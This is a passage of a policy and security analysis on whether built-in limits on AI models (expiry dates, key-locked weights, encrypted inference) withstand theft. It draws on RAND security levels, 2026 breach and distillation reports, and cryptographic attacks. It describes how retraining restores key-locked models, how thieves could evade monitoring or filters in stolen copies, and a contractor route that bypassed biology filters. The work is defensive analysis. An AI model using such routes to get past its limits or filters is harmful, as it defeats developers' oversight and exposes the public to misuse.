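Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it. In a toy version, which would not be secure, a developer hides the numbers 3 and 4 by multiplying each by a secret number, 17. Someone who receives 51 and 68 can add them to get 119 without knowing the secret. The developer then divides by 17 to get 7, the sum of the original numbers. A real scheme adds random errors and supports every operation a computer can do. In 2001, nobody knew whether this was possible, but cryptographers have since built working schemes.

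Most proposals use such schemes to protect the customer. The customer encrypts a question, the developer's server runs the model on the question without decrypting it, and the customer decrypts the answer. To protect a model on an attacker's machine, the developer has to encrypt the weights and keep the key. The machine then produces encrypted answers that the attacker can't read, so the developer decides who can read them.

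With the one-year model, the developer would decrypt customers' answers for twelve months and then stop. A thief who copied the encrypted model could run it but couldn't read the results, and turning back a clock wouldn't change that. The thief couldn't usefully fine-tune the model either, because they couldn't tell what it had learned.

Homomorphic encryption leaves several ways to steal the weights. The key that decrypts the model's answers also decrypts its weights, so it's as valuable to a thief as the model. The developer also has to check that whatever a customer submits for decryption is an answer and not a piece of the weights, because homomorphic encryption doesn't prove which computation the customer ran. And a thief can still take unencrypted weights from the machines that trained the model.

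Obfuscation is meant to remove the need for a key-holder. Buterin explains that leading schemes run the program under homomorphic encryption, then let the user decrypt the result only if they ran the right computation. This conditional decryption is a large part of why obfuscation is so difficult.

Homomorphic encryption is far more practical, but it still makes computing much slower. If encryption multiplied the cost by 10,000, a number chosen only for illustration, RAND's figure of half a cent for 750 words would become $50. A developer that has to decrypt every answer anyway would usually do better to keep the model on its own servers.

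Other cryptographic tools also require a lot of computation. The think tank IFP calls methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that someone ran a computation correctly without revealing its data, "egregiously expensive" for AI. It instead recommends a three-year, $30 million research programme on a hardware defence, tamper-proof chip enclosures.

### Models that work only with a secret key

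Some researchers have tried making a model's accuracy depend on a secret key, which takes much less computation. Without the key, the model still runs but gives bad answers. Pyone, Alam, Xue and Chakraborty each published one such scheme with colleagues in 2020 or 2021, and tested it on small models that sort images into categories.

| Scheme | What the key does | Result without the right key | Result of retraining |
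|---|---|---|---|
| Pyone and colleagues | Shuffles the pixels of each image as the model expects | Accuracy of 20%, against 94% with the key | 2% of the original data raised accuracy by 20 percentage points |
| Alam and colleagues | Decrypts every weight | Random guesses | The researchers reported no recovery with 10% of the data, but didn't describe their method |
| Xue and colleagues | Reverses changes to between 23 and 48 important weights | A drop in accuracy of over 80% | Accuracy recovered to between 56% and 64% |
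| Chakraborty and colleagues | Tells the hardware which signals to flip from positive to negative | A drop in accuracy of 70–80% | A small fraction of the data restored high accuracy |

The retraining results are discouraging for schemes that leave most of what the model has learned in place. Encrypting every weight avoids this weakness, but Alam and colleagues found that decryption more than doubled the time the model took to make a prediction.

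All four schemes share a more basic problem, because an authorised user must hold the key or be able to reach it. A customer with physical access can look in the machine's memory for the key, or for the working weights once the key has unlocked them. Even the pixel-shuffling scheme, which never decrypts weights, needs the key every time someone submits an image. The developer can put the key in a secure enclave, but the scheme is then no more secure than the enclave.

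Key-locked weights are still useful against a thief who steals the file but not the key, such as a remote intruder who copies a backup. But standard encryption of stored files already does this, and cryptographers have tested it far more thoroughly. It's hard to see what key-locking schemes add, except the possibility of building the key into specialised chips at low cost.

### What a thief can do without reading the weights

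Barak and colleagues give an example of how little secrecy may achieve by itself. Alice discovers a fast way to factor large numbers and sells Bob a program that uses it to break RSA, a widely used encryption system. Perfect obfuscation would keep Bob from extracting Alice's method, but he could still use the program to break RSA.

In the same way, a thief with a perfectly obfuscated hacking model could use it to hack. The thief could send it requests as a customer of the developer would, but nobody could monitor the requests, limit their number or cut off access. Restrictions inside the obfuscated program would still apply, but the developer would have to build them all in before the theft. If the thief found a wording that got past the filter, the developer couldn't fix the filter in the stolen copy.

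The thief could also distil the model by training another model on its answers, and could generate as many answers as their computing power allowed. Obfuscation can't prevent this without making the answers useless to everyone.

Indistinguishability obfuscation makes it harder for a developer to deter leaks by hiding a different mark in each customer's copy. If a mark doesn't change any of the program's answers, nobody can tell the marked and unmarked versions apart once they are obfuscated. Barak and colleagues suggest that a mark could survive if it changed the program's answer to one randomly chosen input, and that an obfuscator could then help to hide it.

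### Security that rests on unproved assumptions

Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind these methods are hard. Cryptographers trust a problem mainly because many capable people have tried to solve it and failed, and AI is now making those attempts more productive. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other is a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

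On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, which are meant to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

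According to the companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". A developer that uses cryptography to protect a model therefore can't assume that no attack exists just because none is known. The danger extends beyond secrecy to signatures. If an attacker could forge the signature on a licence, a lock that checked it would open even if the chip and its casing were perfect.

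Efficient homomorphic encryption schemes generally rely on versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure, called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some of these problems and scales much better than previously known methods with *n*, one measure of their size. Before the full paper appeared, Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that nobody could still consider these problems hard for quantum computers. In a later update, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Aaronson added that the computation required also rises steeply with a second measure, the rank, so the effect on real encryption may depend on further improvements.

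The attack is far from practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by outside cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of two NIST standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Those standards fix *n* at 256, while homomorphic schemes typically use a much larger *n*, so the discovery may eventually matter more for encrypted models than for the standards. LWE without the extra structure looks stronger after the research, but it is less efficient, and homomorphic encryption is already slow.

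Obfuscation is in a weaker position because quantum computers would break the bilinear-map assumption in the construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) reports that nobody knows how to build a quantum-resistant version from well-founded assumptions. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several candidates, including one that depends on a newly proposed variant of LWE. That variant offers little reassurance until people have spent years trying to break it.

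AI could shorten that wait. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that, in the best case, AI attacks could give people real confidence in the problems that survive them. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a broken scheme.

Replacing the encryption doesn't protect a copy that has already been stolen, because that copy keeps the old encryption. How long the old encryption has to last depends on the model. If anyone can download an equally capable model in three years, the thief gains little by breaking the encryption in ten.

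## How likely theft is and how much it would change

A limit that a thief can remove is a serious problem only if someone is likely to steal the AI and would gain something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The pessimists assume that capable AI will attract attackers strong enough to take it, and that a copy with its limit removed is as dangerous as an AI that never had one. There is good public evidence that strong attackers want these models and that developers can't reliably keep them out. The danger from a stolen copy would depend on how much computing power the thief has and how soon others release a similar model.

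### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND sorts attacks on AI developers into five classes by the attacker's skills and resources. The classes range from attacks by amateurs to top-priority operations by the world's most capable states, each with roughly 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. Even those states run only a handful of such operations. But they can do more than that budget suggests, because they reuse tools from earlier operations, so an additional attack costs them much less than one developed from scratch.

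Each of RAND's security levels should stop one class of attacker and all the weaker ones:

| Level | Strongest attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who aren't aiming at anyone in particular | Multifactor login and basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, in guarded data centres |
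| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes it hard for authorised staff to copy the weights; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers |

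The layers are independent so that an attacker who gets through one still has to defeat the others. They also have to cover very different threats, since even an excellent firewall won't stop a spy who gets a job in the data centre. RAND lists 38 methods of attack, including exploiting software flaws, bribery and armed break-ins, and warns that strong protection against one kind doesn't make up for a gap in another.

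At level 5, guards would supervise everyone with access to the weights. The developer would make its own hardware and software or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers, and would formally verify the key hardware components. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching this level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also called for new devices that could use the weights to answer requests while keeping them locked inside. Even a level 5 system, by RAND's definition, could only "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the strongest operations.

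The size of the file provides some of the protection. If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets only one megabyte leave each second, copying them would take about 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. But that limit would also allow only about 200 answers of 750 words each per second, so a popular service would need a much higher one, which would let a thief finish sooner. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

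The experts disagreed even more about how to stop states. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant obstacle to the strongest class of attacker. So experts don't agree with the pessimists that a state can always get in, but there isn't much support for assuming that it can't.

A defence that usually works can still fail under repeated attack. If each operation has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 64%. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 operations a year in the second-strongest class, although they have many targets besides AI developers.

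AI may also move attackers into a stronger class. RAND measures an operation partly by the human expertise behind it, and AI can now do some of the work that required it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that a method of running autonomous attacks, which the company first documented in November 2025 in a suspected state campaign, has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. If so, a developer at level 3 may stop fewer criminals than RAND expected in 2024. Defenders can use AI too. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes a break-in that was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for flaws so that the company can fix them.

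### How well the leading developers protect their weights

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. That should stop most criminals, but not skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3, according to Mehta.

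Anthropic disputed this account of the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, which could not independently verify the report. The ratings came from two people familiar with the matter, so the exact level is uncertain.

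The broader conclusion is much better supported, because Anthropic had already accepted it. In a risk report published in August, the company said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as its Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer met the necessary standard. I would give this more weight than the anonymous ratings, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness in public.

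Both companies are trying to improve their security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed its next leading model partly to work on new protections, and that its chief executive said it could wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Six weeks may be enough to fix particular weaknesses, but RAND expected some of the measures for level 5 to take years.

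Better security also slows a company down. Rosen said the companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could delay new models. A developer that does this alone may fall behind its competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, therefore wants the government to require stronger security.

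These ratings matter for self-limiting AI because security and limits tend to stop the same people. A developer at level 3 keeps out most of the criminals who would struggle to remove a limit, so the attackers who get in are disproportionately the ones who can remove it. Suppose a criminal gang has a 1% chance of stealing a model and could remove the limit half the time, while a state has a 20% chance and could remove it 95% of the time. If exactly one of them steals the model, it is almost certainly the state, and the chance that the thief can remove the limit is about 93%. A limit that only stops gangs would add little protection for weights on the developer's own servers. It would be more useful on customers' machines, where the developer's guards and firewalls don't help.

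### Break-ins, leaks and an arrest

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, October 2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for outside security testers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

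The incident is some evidence that Anthropic keeps its weights separate from its office systems. But a hostile state might have been able to do more than the agents did, and it would have had years rather than hours. Internal messages and salary records could also help a spy decide which employees to approach.

Insiders are a separate concern. On 9 October, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. *OpenAI employee arrested* (TechSpot, October 2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng. Even if the accusation is true, eavesdropping might reveal technical secrets but would not by itself give anyone a copy of a model.

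People can also misuse a model without taking its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used its models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access was available for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous requests about biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

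This case illustrates an advantage of built-in limits over external filters. The contractors reached the model by a route that didn't have the biology filters. If Anthropic had left the dangerous knowledge out of the model, it would have been missing on that route too. The contractors could only send requests, so they couldn't have retrained the model to restore the knowledge.

According to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. These were the Meta model that leaked in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

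None of these accounts describes a confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights by a state, but that is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Weights posted on the internet are soon noticed, whereas a government that runs a stolen model in its own data centres has good reason to keep it secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the strongest state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most long-running state intrusions go undiscovered for years.

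The record in other industries suggests that states would try to steal AI models. Researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, have catalogued more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber-espionage and theft of intellectual property between 1995 and 2024. Any precise probability that somebody will steal a particular model next year would be a guess. But a developer that relies on a limit should assume that theft by a state is a realistic possibility, including theft that it never finds out about.

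### Copying abilities without the weights

An attacker may not need to steal a model if they can distil it, which means training another model on its answers. Distillation is also a legitimate and common research technique, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models without permission. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought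 the Chinese government was probably aware of it. PC Gamer reported that when the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander".

Billions of tokens are not nearly enough to train a large language model from scratch. Even the small models that O'Brien and colleagues used to test data filtering were each trained on about 550 billion. A company that distils Claude therefore still needs a capable model of its own, which it can then improve with Claude's answers. The result may also be less capable than it looks. In the April memo, the White House official Michael Kratsios wrote that distilled models could appear to match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. A thief who steals the weights, by contrast, gets everything the original model can do, including things a company distilling it never thought to ask about.

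The copier also chooses which behaviour to copy. In the memo, quoted by ASIS International, Kratsios warned that distillation allows foreign companies to "deliberately strip security protocols" from the new model. The copier can leave the original's refusals out of the training data. Hardware limits aren't copied either, because a clock or licence check in the developer's machines has no effect on a model that someone else trains and runs.

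If a model has no knowledge of dangerous biology, a copier can't use its answers to teach another model much about the subject. So leaving dangerous knowledge out protects against distillation as well as theft, at least until the copier finds the knowledge somewhere else. An expiry date ends the copier's access to new answers from the original model, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the answers already collected or the model trained on them.

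Developers can make distillation harder by limiting each account's requests and watching for suspicious ones. But according to Just Security, the campaigns that came to light in February 2026 relied on fraudulent accounts and other ways of avoiding detection. A congressional investigation also found that Chinese users and firms had kept their access through resellers and other middlemen after American companies tightened their controls.

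These distillation campaigns partly weaken the claim that capable AI will attract the strongest thieves. A state may not want to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal weights if its companies can get much of the benefit from the model's answers. But the campaigns also show how much the copiers value these abilities, and the same state may both distill a model and steal its weights. If developers got better at blocking distillation, theft would become more attractive.

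### The computing power a thief needs

Besides the weights and the architecture, a thief needs computing power to run the model. Enough for small-scale use is cheap. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, $1 million would buy at least 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. Newer models may cost more to run, but running one on a small scale would still cost far less than developing a leading model.

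Running AI agents on a large scale is expensive. Suppose each agent works all day and uses ten million tokens. At half a cent per thousand tokens, each would cost $50 a day. Ten thousand agents would cost $500,000 a day, or about $180 million a year. A large state could afford this, but most criminal groups couldn't.

The thief also needs chips to run the model. A criminal could rent some from a cloud company under a false name, but renting thousands might attract attention. A state can use its own data centres. If each copy of a stolen model needed 16 chips, the 450,000 smuggled chips in the estimate that Tavenner cites could run about 28,000 copies at once. The chips' owners presumably already use them for other work, so they would have to give up some of that work to run the stolen model.

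Whether the unlimited copy is as dangerous as an AI that never had a limit therefore depends on what the thief wants to do. Someone who wants help with one attack may need only 16 chips for a few days, so for that purpose the stolen copy may be as dangerous as the pessimists say. But automating AI research or running a national surveillance system takes a great many chips for a long time, and a thief without them can do only a small part of what the developer could do with the same model.

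A stolen copy also doesn't include the developer's later improvements. To keep up, the thief has to break in again or improve the model alone. A state with its own AI companies could continue training the model and might learn enough from it to improve its other models. A gang would probably just use it until something better was available for free.

### A three-month gap

That might not take long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

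If anyone can download an equally capable model three months later, a theft gives the thief only a temporary advantage. Suppose an open-weight model will match the limited one after *g* months, and a thief steals the limited model after *t* months and takes *r* months to remove the limit. The thief then gets an unlimited model *g* − *t* − *r* months sooner than without the theft, or no sooner if that number is zero or less.

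The table uses one month for the theft and one month for removing the limit. It assumes that the open-weight model either has no such limit or has one that users can easily remove, as they can with trained refusals.

| Months until an open-weight model catches up | Months the limit holds if nobody steals the model | Months of early access a thief gets | Share of the protected time lost to theft |
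|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 12 | 12 | 10 | 83% |

If a similar model without the limit becomes available after three months, the theft removes only one month of protection. But the limit would have provided only three months of protection even without the theft. A short gap therefore makes both theft and a limit on one developer's model less important. For example, a one-year expiry date does nothing to stop misuse in month five if people can download a similar model with no expiry date in month three.

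This is a serious problem for proposals that depend on one careful developer. It is less of a problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, which would put the checks in every powerful chip and so cover open-weight models too. A limit that prevents accidents with the developer's own copy is also still useful. If that model is the first with a dangerous ability, it may also be the first that could cause a particular kind of accident, which a shutdown goal could prevent whatever other companies release later.

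Even a three-month lead gives a developer some time to fix software flaws before the open-weight model can exploit them. A thief who gets access a month early shortens that time by a third.

The three-month figure probably understates the advantage a thief could get. It compares publicly available models, but someone who breaks into a developer's network may be able to steal an unreleased one. It is also an average over many abilities, and the gap may be longer for the dangerous ones. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. And if AI progress speeds up, a model that is only three months behind the best one may be much weaker.

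The gap may also depend partly on copying. Several of the companies that the US agencies accused of distillation, including Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, publish open-weight models. If distillation helps them keep up, blocking it would widen the gap. Limits on the leading models would then stay effective for longer, but those models would also become more valuable to steal. A developer that stops distillation therefore needs better protection for its weights.

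Even a few weeks with a stolen model could sometimes do lasting damage. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and they are keeping their methods secret. Someone who stole one of those models might be able to use it to find the same weaknesses. The US National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, as Faisal notes, so a thief could have plenty of data to decrypt. If an open-weight model found the weaknesses three months later, everyone would have a strong reason to replace the affected encryption, but doing so wouldn't protect data the thief had already read.
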